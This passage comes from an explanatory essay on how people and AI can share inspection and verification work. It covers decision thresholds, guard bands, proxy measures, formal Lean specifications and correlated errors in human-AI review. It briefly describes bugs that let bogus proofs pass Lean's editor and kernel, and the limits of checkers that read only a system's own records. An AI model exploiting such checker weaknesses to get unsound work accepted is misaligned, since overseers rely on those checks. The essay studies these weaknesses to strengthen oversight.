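This applies the rule Jeffrey uses, which is to choose the action with the greater expected value. He points out that such a choice often requires only the ratios of certain differences in value. It is therefore enough to say how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed cancer, without giving the missed cancer a value of its own.

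Suppose one inspector thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Her colleague thinks a miss is 99 times as bad, so his threshold is 1/100, or 1%. An item with a 3% chance of being faulty passes under her threshold and fails under his, although they agree on every fact about it. A further test might change the 3% estimate, but until it does, they can't use the evidence to decide which of them is right.

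The formula also works backwards, so anyone who uses a threshold *t* is behaving as if a miss were (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who leaves a classifier to flag whatever is more likely than not to be faulty has set *t* at 50%, and so has treated the two errors as equally bad. Few people running a cancer programme would agree to weigh them equally.

In the invented screening figures, the more cautious reader raised 29.7 false alarms for each extra cancer she found. Her extra caution is therefore worthwhile only to someone who thinks a miss is at least 29.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The inspector who put that ratio at 19 to 1 would reject the extra caution, while her colleague who put it at 99 to 1 would welcome it.

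The derivation assumes only two possible verdicts, the same costs for every item, and that *p* is a probability. A third option, such as sending the case to a specialist, changes the calculation. A suspicion score of 3 out of 100 can be treated as a 3% probability only after someone has checked that about 3% of the cases with that score are faulty, a property engineers call calibration.

### Guard bands

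Metrologists, who study measurement, have dealt with a physical version of this problem for decades. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the standard guide, was written by a joint committee of international bodies and published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). It distinguishes the limit that an item's true value must meet from the limit that its measured value must meet. The gap between these limits is a *guard band*. A *decision rule* documents how measurement uncertainty counts towards the verdict.

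Suppose a shaft may be no thicker than 10.0 mm, and a gauge reads 9.9 mm with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 mm, which is roughly the typical size of its error. Assume that, given the reading, the probabilities for the true thickness follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 9.9 mm. The limit is one standard uncertainty above the reading, so the chance that the shaft is too thick is about 16%. To keep that chance below 5%, an inspector has to accept only readings below about 9.84 mm, which is 1.64 standard uncertainties under the limit.

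The shaft that reads 9.9 mm now fails, although it is 84% likely to be sound. Among shafts with that reading, the manufacturer scraps about five good ones for every bad one.

A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. OIML gives the example of police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. If the limit is 100 km/h and the radar's standard uncertainty is 2% of the speed, they should issue tickets only when the radar reads about 107 km/h or more.

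Applied to the shaft, these rules and the threshold formula give the following:

| Decision rule | Highest accepted reading | Chance of a fault at that reading | Implied cost of a miss to cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard band | 10.0 mm | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| Cap of 5% | 9.84 mm | 5% | 19 to 1 |
| Guard band of two standard uncertainties | 9.80 mm | 2.3% | 43 to 1 |
| Cap of 1% | 9.77 mm | 1% | 99 to 1 |
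| Reject only when 99.9% sure of a fault | 10.31 mm | 99.9% | 1 to 999 |

The last column, inferred from the formula, gives the cost ratio at which each rule would be the cheapest. Metrologists more often start from the probability they will tolerate. The third row is the default rule in one ISO standard for showing that a product meets its specification.

The guide leaves the choice of row open. It calls the choices of both limits "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences, and it treats the problem as a direct calculation only when the goal is to minimise cost and someone has supplied an economic model. The laboratory states the uncertainty and somebody else sets the band. This is close to the arrangement Jeffrey wanted, and it shows that the proposal's division can work in an ordinary laboratory.

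In practice, a default can settle the choice. Under its published policy, *Decision Rule*, the testing company TÜV Rheinland applies no guard band unless the standard requires one or the customer asks for one. When neither does, the company leaves measurement uncertainty out of both the verdict and the report, which reads "Pass" or "Fail". By contrast, an appendix to UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) explains why simple acceptance criteria cannot define a valid decision rule on their own. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because TÜV Rheinland cites an international guide under which, as OIML describes it, laboratories control their instruments and procedures so tightly that they can treat the uncertainty as negligible. Still, a customer who receives only a "Pass" can't tell whether the reading was 9.5 mm or 9.99 mm, and may never learn that there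 was a rule to choose.

Guard bands transfer only partly to AI. They protect against errors that scatter around the true value, and the guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected every significant systematic error it knows of. The tool at the packaging site repeatedly underrated deviations. No guard band calculated from its performance at the sterile site would have been wide enough, because the problem did not appear there. Even when errors are random, limited testing calls for a wider band. In the guide's example of a banned steroid in livestock, a laboratory that has tested only ten samples uses a multiplier of 1.83 instead of 1.64.

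### Choices inside the probability

Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists could report probabilities and let others decide whether to accept a hypothesis. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%. Accepting that hypothesis also requires judging how much evidence is enough, so the scientist still makes a value judgement.

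In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas endorses this regress argument and writes that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics never addressed it. But Jeffrey did address it on the last page of his article, replying that it is no more scientists' job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. He also counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

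His reply is convincing for beliefs, because a person can be 80% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about her own confidence. It is less convincing for a report that other people will act on. A company selling a system that prints "3%" has decided that it tested the system enough to stand behind the number.

How much this matters depends on the threshold. If the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 4%, the inspector with the 5% threshold still passes the item and her colleague with the 1% threshold still rejects it. With a threshold of 3%, the same imprecision could reverse the verdict. So the regress doesn't matter far from the threshold, but engineers need to know where the threshold will be to decide how much testing is enough, which means they can't finish the factual part before the people who deal with values begin theirs.

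The chance that a shaft is too thick also depends on what the inspector knew before measuring it. The 16% for the shaft applies if she knew almost nothing. If she knows that the factory's shafts average 9.5 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, she can combine this with the reading of 9.9 mm using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability. The chance is then about 1 in 90,000. If the factory's shafts average 10.2 mm, the same reading gives a chance of 76%. All three figures are correct for the information behind them. Whether to count a supplier's record against an individual shaft is mostly a technical question, but counting the record of other people from the same school against an individual welder also raises a question of fairness. An AI trained on past results may use such information without anyone having decided that it should.

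Douglas extends the argument from accepting a conclusion to choosing methods, recording data and interpreting results. Her main case resembles the reading of medical images. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide has to risk either missing a cancer or raising a false alarm. Too many misses make dioxin look safer than it is and lead to weak regulation, while too many false alarms lead to needlessly costly rules. An industry-sponsored re-reading in the 1990s made dioxin look less dangerous, and its results helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

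A pathologist could try to record her uncertainty about each slide and carry it through to the final result, but Douglas argues that researchers often cannot estimate that uncertainty. For example, studies of causes of death rely on death certificates, which are particularly unreliable for some rare cancers, and the certificates' error rate is not well known.

The number of tumours is still a matter of fact. Douglas insists that values may affect how much evidence someone requires but may never replace it. For example, a manufacturer's wish to sell a batch is not evidence that the batch is sound.

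Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, and bases a new version on the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. Form also matters in checking work, because a label such as "low risk" has a threshold built into it, like the "suspicious" and "clear" marks on the mammograms. If readers always follow the label, the label is effectively the decision. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of credit scores in the SCHUFA case.

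### What the system measures, and whom it fails

Measuring the wrong thing accurately is harder to notice than the errors discussed so far, which come from measuring the right thing inaccurately. A measurement is *valid* if it captures what its users think it captures, but inspectors often have to measure a proxy instead of the property they care about. A drinks company can find out a can's bursting strength only by bursting it, so it has to judge the cans it sells by a proxy such as the thickness of the metal.

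The best-known failure of a proxy in this area comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it underestimated the needs of Black patients, because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Even accurate predictions of cost could therefore be wrong about need. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argue in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) that many of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from this kind of mismatch between a concept and the quantity used to measure it.

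Changing the pass mark can't correct for a bad proxy. If a score uses medical bills as a proxy for illness and ranks a very ill patient with low bills below a less ill patient with high ones, every pass mark either gives both patients the same result or favours the less ill one.

Training labels raise the same problem earlier in the process. A developer trains a system on past cases labelled with the right answer, but for some cases nobody knows the right answer. When doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest, no one can find out whether that patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compared several equally justifiable ways of labelling such cases. The resulting models performed about equally well on patients whose outcomes were known, but their predictions for the others could differ drastically.

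That result makes it hard to settle the matter by testing, because an ordinary accuracy test uses cases with known answers, and the models look alike on those. Inspection also has many cases whose answers are unknown. A factory that scraps every rejected part never learns which of them were sound. In breast screening, some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and doctors usually can't tell which. A developer who labels every confirmed tumour "cancer" trains the system to find the harmless ones too. Whether it should find them depends on what screening is for, and the developer has decided that by choosing the labels.

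A single pass mark can also affect groups very differently. Suppose that, of the 100 women with cancer in the earlier example, 40 have dense breast tissue, which makes tumours harder to see on an X-ray. A reader with an overall sensitivity of 80% might find 54 of the 60 cancers in the other women but only 26 of the 40 in women with dense tissue, giving miss rates of 10% and 35%. The programme could lower the threshold for women with dense tissue, but more of the healthy women among them would then get a frightening letter. If the probabilities are well calibrated and each type of error does the same harm to every woman, a single probability threshold gives the lowest total harm. The programme can then bring the miss rates closer together only by accepting more total harm, and the formula doesn't determine whether it should.

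The formula also adds up losses that may fall on different people. OIML calls the chance of a false acceptance the consumer's risk and the chance of a false rejection the producer's risk, after the people who often bear the loss. A woman deciding whether to attend screening faces both risks herself, so she could in principle choose her own ratio. When an inspector checks a weld, the contractor pays for a false alarm, but a miss endangers the people who later walk underneath. If the contractor sets the ratio, it will probably be too low.

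Average scores hide such differences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines a challenge in which researchers tried to predict people's life outcomes, with weak results. It takes those results as a reason to expect that such models will have low average accuracy and will consistently perform poorly for large subgroups. It also applies Rudner's point to interpreting test scores. Wrongly concluding that life outcomes are hardly predictable may leave policy less effective than it could be, while wrongly concluding the opposite may harm the people the policy was meant to help. An organisation takes the same kind of risk when it decides from a test score that an AI is good enough to check welds.

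### The choices people have to own

The claim that checking is factual and deciding is evaluative is therefore false as it stands. A more modest claim survives: people can settle most of the value judgements in a check before the check begins, if they know where those judgements are. For the division to hold, someone with the authority to do so has to decide:

- what counts as a fault, including which proxy stands in for it and how the developer labels cases whose true answer nobody knows
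- what background information the system may use about an item or a person
- how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, separately for each use of the finding
- how unequal the error rates may be between groups
- how much testing is enough before anyone relies on the system's probabilities

The AI should report a calibrated probability and indicate how uncertain it is, and a rule written down by people should determine whether the result is a pass or a fail. An auditor can then work out how heavily the rule weighs a wrong pass against a wrong fail, and ask whether anyone would defend that weighting.

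Douglas gives a reason to doubt that this will be enough. She considers a scheme in which overseers handle the value questions so that scientists can concentrate on facts. This is much like the proposal, with scientists in place of the AI. The overseers would need to follow the work at every stage and have the power to change it, and even then they would depend on the scientists to tell them where the errors might be. Before the first atomic test, physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a risk few people outside Los Alamos could have thought to ask about, and Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was negligible.

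The people who choose a threshold for an AI are in the same position as the overseers. They can set it at 1% and sign the document. But if an engineer chose the labels two years earlier without telling anyone there was a choice, the people setting the threshold have formal authority over the trade-off, while the engineer had much of the real authority. The developer therefore has to give them a record of the choices made in building the system, including the alternatives it rejected and the cases where those alternatives would have given different answers.

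## Writing the standard the AI checks against

Once people have settled the value judgements in a check, somebody has to write them into a specification. If the specification captures what its owner wants, the owner can hand all the checking to an AI and still control the goal. This works best in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof completely against a statement a person wrote.

### One line written by people

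Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Its core, the *kernel*, accepts a proof only if each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and the AI company Anthropic released the first complete Lean version in September 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's companion document, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, says that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

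A mathematician who wants to know whether the proof is correct can therefore read its one-line statement, check that the symbols have their usual meaning, and rely on the kernel for the rest. She doesn't have to trust the agents or read their 13 million lines. Anthropic also had a program confirm that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's community library. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a larger team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof without adding anything for people to check.

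The statement is not always so easy to read. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

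*Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in a few lines of Lean, without the proof. Those lines depend on the definitions of "sporadic" and "Lie type" (the name for 16 of the families in the classification), so anyone who relies on the theorem has to check the definitions too.

If the definition of "Lie type" accidentally covered every simple group, the theorem would become trivial, and the kernel would accept a short, worthless proof of it. If the definition were too narrow, the list would omit some real group, the theorem would be false, and nobody could prove it. Trying to prove the theorem therefore exposes a list that is too short, but not one that is too broad. Similarly, loose clauses in inspection standards survive because hardly anyone contests a wrongful pass.

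### Checking the checker

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. For validity, it recommends stricter checks the less a reader trusts the proof's author, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Tick marks in Lean's editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of the statement |
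| List of the axioms used | Exposes unfinished steps and extra assumptions |
| Replaying the stored proof through the kernel | Catches some bugs and tricks in how Lean recorded the proof |
| Comparison with a statement in a separate, trusted file | Confirms that the proof is of the right statement, and keeps the author's code away from the checker |

Even the strictest of these assumes that the kernel works and that whoever wrote the trusted statement made no mistake.

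People found ways around several of these checks in 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made the editor show ticks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem. Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results for the same operation, which created a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The bug was not in the kernel, and the list of axioms reveals the problem because the bogus proof needs an extra one. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms.

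A more serious bug was in the kernel itself. The Lean Language Reference's July 2026 release note, *Lean 4.32.2*, reports that a malicious program could make the kernel accept any theorem, even under the strictest check. Because of this bug, the kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, which had an unrelated bug. Developers have fixed both bugs.

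Anthropic finished its proof about three weeks after that release and ran it through two external checkers, one of them nanoda. Using two checkers is much safer than using one, but somebody still has to maintain them. Lean's code is public, and skilled people enjoy trying to break it. Few inspection systems get that kind of scrutiny, so their owners should assume they contain bugs nobody has looked for.

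### What a proof leaves out

Programmers can also prove that a piece of software has a stated property for every possible input. For example, a hospital might want a program to sort its waiting list by urgency, and specify that each patient in the output must be at least as urgent as the next. A program that returns an empty list would satisfy this, so the hospital also has to specify that everyone on the original list appears exactly once. Even then, it hasn't specified which of two equally urgent patients goes first, and the order matters to both of them.

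Real specifications have such gaps too. lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib that its developers rewrote in Lean and proved correct for every possible input. A researcher who attacked it found two bugs, both outside the proved code. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, which makes a program unusable, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was in the C++ software that runs Lean programs, and the proofs assume that this software works.

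*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes the same point about seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved that it matches its specification. The proof holds only relative to that specification, and it depends on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code.

Ghanem's main subject is software teams in which AI models write the code, defend it and attack it to find flaws. Models from one family may share blind spots, so a tester may miss exactly the errors that the builder makes. Let *b* be the probability that the builder makes an error in a given situation, and *t* the probability that the tester misses it. Both vary from one situation to another. If nothing else links the two, the average chance that an error gets through is

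E[*b* × *t*] = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*),

where E is the average over situations. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the situations that are hard for the builder are also hard for the tester.

This term can be large. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 requirements are clear and 100 are ambiguous. The builder gets 1% of the clear ones and 50% of the ambiguous ones wrong, and the tester misses errors at the same two rates, so each has an average rate of 5.9%. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate of three or four missed errors, but the tester will miss about 25, nearly all of them in the ambiguous requirements. If a team tests the tester by planting errors evenly across the requirements, it will find that the tester misses about 6% of them, although the tester misses about 43% of the builder's actual errors.

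The figures are invented, but there is evidence of the pattern. Ghanem cites an experiment in which Javier Ron and colleagues had five coding agents, using 23 models, write 48 programs to one specification. The programs often failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Variety still helps, since a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

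Ghanem accepts that different models, conventional analysis tools and proofs can supply much of the independent checking, and does not argue that people are better testers. But these methods all check a program against a specification, and none can determine whether the specification itself is right. Ghanem leaves that decision to the person or organisation the system is for, because they are entitled to decide what it should do, even if they sometimes decide badly. Because the argument rests on entitlement, it should still hold as models improve, although Ghanem allows that changes in governance or in machine reasoning could alter the conclusion.

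### When AI writes the specification

There is much less evidence on how often AI-written specifications match what their owners meant than on how well AI writes proofs. The Fermat project gives some indirect evidence because its agents wrote the statements of about 30,000 intermediate theorems. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on it began, and they caught several false ones early. But on the last day, an agent reported that a lemma it had approved that morning was false. Another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had reasoned about but not computed.

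"Several" is not an error rate. It also counts only false statements, and a statement can be true without being the one somebody wanted.

A badly chosen clause in a standard can do more harm than a false lemma in mathematics. Nobody can prove a false lemma, so the agents lose some time and try another. A requirement isn't true or false, so no failed proof will expose a bad one. Products will conform to the bad clause, the AI will correctly report that they conform, and nobody will notice a problem until the harm it should have prevented has happened.

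Someone who knows the intention has to judge how well a draft matches it. For example, before seeing any draft, the owner could write down 50 cases and the verdict each deserves, then count how many the draft gets right. This tests only for misunderstandings the owner thought of, but it would catch the empty waiting list.

### When the record can't settle the question

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system's own records are sometimes not enough to determine whether it has kept to its goal, so a more capable checker does not always help. One example is a reference in a scientific paper, which may list authors, a title, a journal and a year even though the cited work does not exist. Someone who reads only the citing paper sees the same text either way and has to search the literature to find out. Li and colleagues cite an audit of biomedical papers from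 early 2026 that found invented references in about one of every 277 papers.

Their Proposition 1 rests on two assumptions:

- Two possible situations leave exactly the same record, but the system has kept to its goal in one and departed from it in the other.
- The checker's answer depends only on that record and on the checker's own fixed settings.

The checker receives the same input in both situations, so it gives the same answer. The right answers differ, so that answer is wrong in one of the situations. More checkers reading the same record would not help, and neither would a larger or better-trained one.

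The first assumption holds only in some deployments. It would fail if the AI had to attach a publisher-authenticated copy of each cited paper, because real and invented references would then leave different records. It also fails wherever the record alone is enough to settle the question, as a complete formal proof is for its stated theorem.

The proposition rules out only a checker that reads nothing but the record and is right every time. Such a checker can still be right most of the time. A program that declared every biomedical paper free of invented references would have been right about 276 times in 277, but it would have been useless because it would never have caught an invented reference. The proposition also does not show that a person must supply what is missing from the record, since a database, a sensor or an authenticated identity can do it, and software can look up a reference.

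Li and colleagues conclude that human judgement is an "ineliminable structural requirement", which is a much stronger claim than the proposition. Their conclusion relies on a separate premise, that an AI serving human purposes has to take its goals from people or institutions with the authority to set them. A reader who rejects that premise can still accept the proof. They treat who may revise the goal as a normative question, and leave it to society to decide whether the goal is legitimate.

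The proof extends to specifications if a suitable pair of situations exists, and one is easy to construct. Suppose two hospitals send a developer the same sentence about sorting their waiting lists, but one wants to settle ties by time waited and the other by age. The developer sends both the same program. No checker that reads only the sentence and the program can tell which hospital got what it wanted. Somebody has to ask the hospitals or find out from something else they have written.

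### "Adequate" and "reasonable"

Many standards require "adequate" ventilation or "reasonable" care. Drafters often choose such words because they can't foresee every case. Someone then has to decide what the word covers, and if that decision applies to all later cases, it is a new rule.

If a building standard requires "adequate" lighting on stairs, an AI that inspects 4,000 staircases has to decide what counts as adequate. If it passes nearly every staircase above 50 lux (a measure of illumination) and fails nearly every one below, it has turned "adequate" into "at least 50 lux", although the people who wrote the standard never agreed to that figure. Human inspectors also make rules this way, but 40 inspectors will set different thresholds. This is unfair to building owners, but it makes the disagreement visible. A single AI hides the disagreement by applying one interpretation to all 4,000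 staircases.

Asking several AI systems doesn't solve this. They may all interpret the word the same way because they were trained on similar text. The coding agents in Ron's experiment failed together most often where the specification was hard or ambiguous.

The owner of the standard can replace a vague word with a number, which makes the checking mechanical. But a minimum of 50 lux would fail a staircase at 45 lux that has bright strips on every step, and pass one that averages 60 lux but has a dark corner at the top. Alternatively, the owner can keep the word and restrict how the AI applies it. The AI measures the light, notes anything unusual, applies any interpretations the owner has published, and refers the remaining cases to a person, who decides them and records why. After 20 similar decisions, the owner may want to turn them into a clause.

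The owner can find out which words need this treatment by giving the same 100 cases to several qualified people who don't consult each other. If they mostly agree on how a word applies, it has a settled meaning that the owner can test an AI against. Otherwise, the AI has no standard to check against yet, and any verdict it gives will rest partly on its own rule.

### Drafts and objections from AI

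AI can be very good at finding gaps in a text. When Axiom's agents translated the classification proof into Lean, they exposed errors in arguments that mathematicians had relied on for decades. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more substantial. One was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes a different route around it. Trail of Bits found Lean's editor bug while using an AI model to test a new method of code review. Few people have studied an ordinary inspection standard as closely as mathematicians study proofs, so an AI told to make every clause precise would probably find many gaps.

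However, making a goal precise involves choices. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) describes an interview with a consultant on underwater vehicles whose customer wanted the whole operation to run at the push of a button. The project had to break this wish into 250 testable parts. All 250 could pass without giving the customer what she had in mind, and if she had to approve each one, she might not notice one that was too easy to satisfy.

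The Fermat logs contain a harmless example of a changed goal. On the tenth day, an agent found that one intermediate statement needed difficult work with nothing available to build on, so it replaced the statement with an easier algebraic version. This was sensible because the final theorem stayed the same, and the substitute was useful only if it still led to that theorem.

A standard has this protection only if its purpose stays fixed while the clauses change. An AI drafting clauses that other machines can easily check might replace "the alarm wakes a sleeping resident" with "the alarm reaches 75 decibels at the bedroom door". An inspector can check the second requirement in a minute, but it does nothing for a deaf resident.

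Letting AI criticise a standard is worthwhile, because a mistaken objection wastes only the time it takes to reject it. Letting AI draft the standard is riskier, because a mistake in the draft becomes part of the standard unless somebody notices it. Drafting is still acceptable if the standard's owner has something other than the draft to compare it with.

### Who may change a clause

Ghanem reserves every change to the specification for its owner, with the rule that a "machine may draft, not decide". Li and colleagues likewise keep the setting and revising of goals for people or institutions, while AI contributes analysis and advice. An organisation could put this into practice as follows:

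1. The owner of the standard, a named person or committee, writes down the purpose of each clause in ordinary words, with examples that should pass and examples that should fail. This comes before any AI draft, because people who start from a machine's text tend to adopt its assumptions.
2. Anyone may propose a clause or a change, including an inspector, an AI or a member of the public. The proposal gives the reason and at least one alternative wording.
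3. A different AI system and an experienced inspector look for a case that satisfies the new wording but defeats its purpose, and for one that serves the purpose but fails.
4. An AI applies the old and new wordings to past cases. People read the cases where the verdict changes.
5. The owner hears from those who would bear the misses and the false alarms, and approves or refuses each clause separately. No clause takes effect merely because nobody objected in time.
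6. The approved text goes into a file that the checking AI can read but not alter, and every verdict records which version it used.
7. If the wording doesn't settle a case, the AI refers it to an inspector. The inspector's decision applies to that case alone until the owner adopts it as a general interpretation.
8. Any inspector may suspend a clause that seems to be causing harm, and people then judge the affected cases themselves. Only the owner may change the clause or bring it back.

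Corrections of apparent misprints should go through the same steps, because a missing condition can look like a misprint and still change what the clause requires. AI makes the second, third and fourth steps quick and easy, so proposals may arrive much faster than the owner can study them. Someone who approves 250 clauses in an afternoon has only formal authority over them, so the owner should limit how many to consider at a time.

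## Choosing who decides each case

Once the owner of a standard has approved its clauses and the pass mark, somebody or something has to apply them to each case. An organisation can divide that work between people and AI in at least six ways:

- An AI advises. A person examines every case with the AI's finding in view and gives the verdict.
- An AI is the second reader. It and a person judge each case separately, and another person settles their disagreements.
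- An AI releases low-risk cases that nobody reads, and people judge the rest.
- An AI may approve a case, but only a person may refuse one.
- An AI decides alone, and people can appeal.
- An AI produces the work and people verify it, which reverses the proposal.

A system may be good enough for one of these arrangements and still not be allowed to use it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil rates what an AI agent can do separately from what the company permits it to do. The capability rating limits how high the permission level can be, and the company can set it lower if mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse. There are five permission levels. At the second, the agent only advises. At the third, it acts, but a person approves its actions, or the company can reverse them or limit the damage. At the fourth,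 nobody approves individual actions. An AI that releases cases that no person has read is therefore at the fourth level, even if the cases are routine.

### The same 100,000 items under different rules

Suppose 100,000 items need checking and 600 of them are faulty. An inspector has a sensitivity of 80% and flags 3% of the sound items. An AI has a sensitivity of 85% and flags 4% of the sound ones. Working alone, the inspector misses 120 faults and raises 2,982 false alarms, while the AI misses 90 and raises 3,976. (All these figures are invented.)

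Now let both of them judge every item, and assume that their errors are independent. If the organisation rejects whatever either one flags, a fault gets through only when both miss it:

600 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 18 misses

99,400 × (1 − 0.97 × 0.96) ≈ 6,839 false alarms

If it rejects only what both flag, the result is

600 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.85) = 192 misses

99,400 × 0.03 × 0.04 ≈ 119 false alarms.

The two readers disagree about roughly 6,900 items, of which 174 are faulty. If a senior inspector examines these and judges 80% of the faulty ones and 90% of the sound ones correctly, there are 53 misses and 791 false alarms in total, fewer of each than with either reader alone. The improvement depends heavily on the senior inspector's accuracy, though, and 80% and 90% may be optimistic for items that two readers disagreed about.

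This arrangement doesn't save any work if the organisation used to have one reader per item, because people now do about 107,000 readings instead of 100,000. It saves nearly half the work if the organisation used to have two readers per item, as many breast-screening programmes do.

When the AI only advises, the result depends on how the inspector resolves the 6,900 cases where the two disagree, so their separate error rates aren't enough to predict it. An inspector who ignores the advice misses 120 faults, and one who always follows it misses 90. At best, she would side with the AI only when it was right, missing 18 faults and raising 119 false alarms. At worst, she would side with it only when it was wrong, missing 192 and raising 6,839. An organisation therefore has to test the pair together. The inspector is also likely to pick up some of the AI's errors by seeing its finding before she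 has formed her own view.

### When both readers miss the same faults

Independence is the least realistic assumption in these calculations, as it was for the two radiologists. If the AI still misses 90 faults in total, but 60 of them are among the 120 that she misses, then rejecting whatever either one flags leaves 60 misses instead of 18.

| Rule | Misses if errors are independent | Misses if errors overlap | False alarms | Items people read |
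|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 120 | 120 | 2,982 | 100,000 |
| AI alone | 90 | 90 | 3,976 | 0 |
| Reject if either flags | 18 | 60 | 6,839 | 100,000 |
| Reject if both flag | 192 | 150 | 119 | 100,000 |
| Senior inspector settles disagreements | 53 | 78 | 791 | about 107,000 |

The covariance formula in Ghanem's paper gives a 0.10 chance that the person and the AI both miss a fault. Multiplying their average error rates accounts for 0.03 of this, and the overlap between their errors accounts for the other 0.07, so the overlap matters more than the error rates do.

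Overlapping errors can also change which rule is better. Rejecting on either flag instead of both adds about 6,720 false alarms. It prevents 174 misses if the errors are independent, or one for every 39 extra false alarms, but only 90 if they overlap, or one for every 75. Someone who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore reject on either flag when errors are independent, but only on both when they overlap.

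False alarms can overlap too, since a scratch that looks like a crack may fool both the inspector and the AI. If the AI flags half of the 2,982 sound items that the inspector flags, requiring both to flag an item produces 1,491 false alarms, not 119.

To measure the overlap, the organisation has to give the inspector and the AI the same cases, with known answers, and count how often both are wrong. Their separate accuracy figures aren't enough to calculate it. The test needs many faulty cases. With only 20, the expected number of shared misses is 0.6 if the errors are independent and 2 if they overlap as above, and a single test could easily fail to tell these apart.

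### Releasing cases that nobody reads

An AI that scores every item can also reduce how much the inspector has to read. Suppose it releases the 60,000 items it considers safest, and 18 of them are faulty. The inspector reads the other 40,000, which contain 582 faults, and misses a fifth of those, or about 116. Including the 18 the AI released, about 134 faults are missed, compared with 120 when she read everything.

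She would break even by finding 480 of the 582 faults, a sensitivity of about 82.5%. This seems achievable because she has more time for each item and faults make up 1.5% of her pile instead of 0.6%, but it is a guess until someone measures it. Her false alarms should also fall, though probably by less than the 60% cut in the number of items she reads, because the sound items left in her pile are the ones that look suspicious.

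Here an overlap in errors helps. If she would have missed 12 of the 18 released faults anyway, total misses are 126.

If each reading takes two minutes, skipping these readings saves 2,000 hours of work and leads to about 14 extra misses, or about 140 hours saved per miss. An organisation could reasonably accept that if inspectors used those hours to prevent more harm elsewhere. It would be harder to defend if the organisation employed fewer inspectors instead.

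The average also doesn't show which faults the AI releases. *SB 1120* (2024), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a hospital that used data on 15,000 pneumonia patients to train models to identify those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended treating people with asthma as outpatients. Asthmatics in the data were less likely to die of pneumonia, but only because hospitals gave them extra care. A release rule based on that model would have sent some of the highest-risk patients home, and the model's overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

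People can guard against this by naming groups of items that the AI may never release, whatever their scores. They can also read a random sample of the released items. In the example, only 1 released item in 3,333 is faulty, so a sample of 1,000 would usually contain no faults. Such a sample could reveal a badly broken system, but it couldn't confirm that the number of faulty items released is 18.

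### Learning to defer

A release rule normally looks only at the AI's score. *Learning to defer*, a method that David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced in 2018, also takes account of how well the person would do. The developer gives the model three options (pass, fail or hand over) and trains it on cases that come with both the true answer and the answer a person gave. The model learns to hand over a case when

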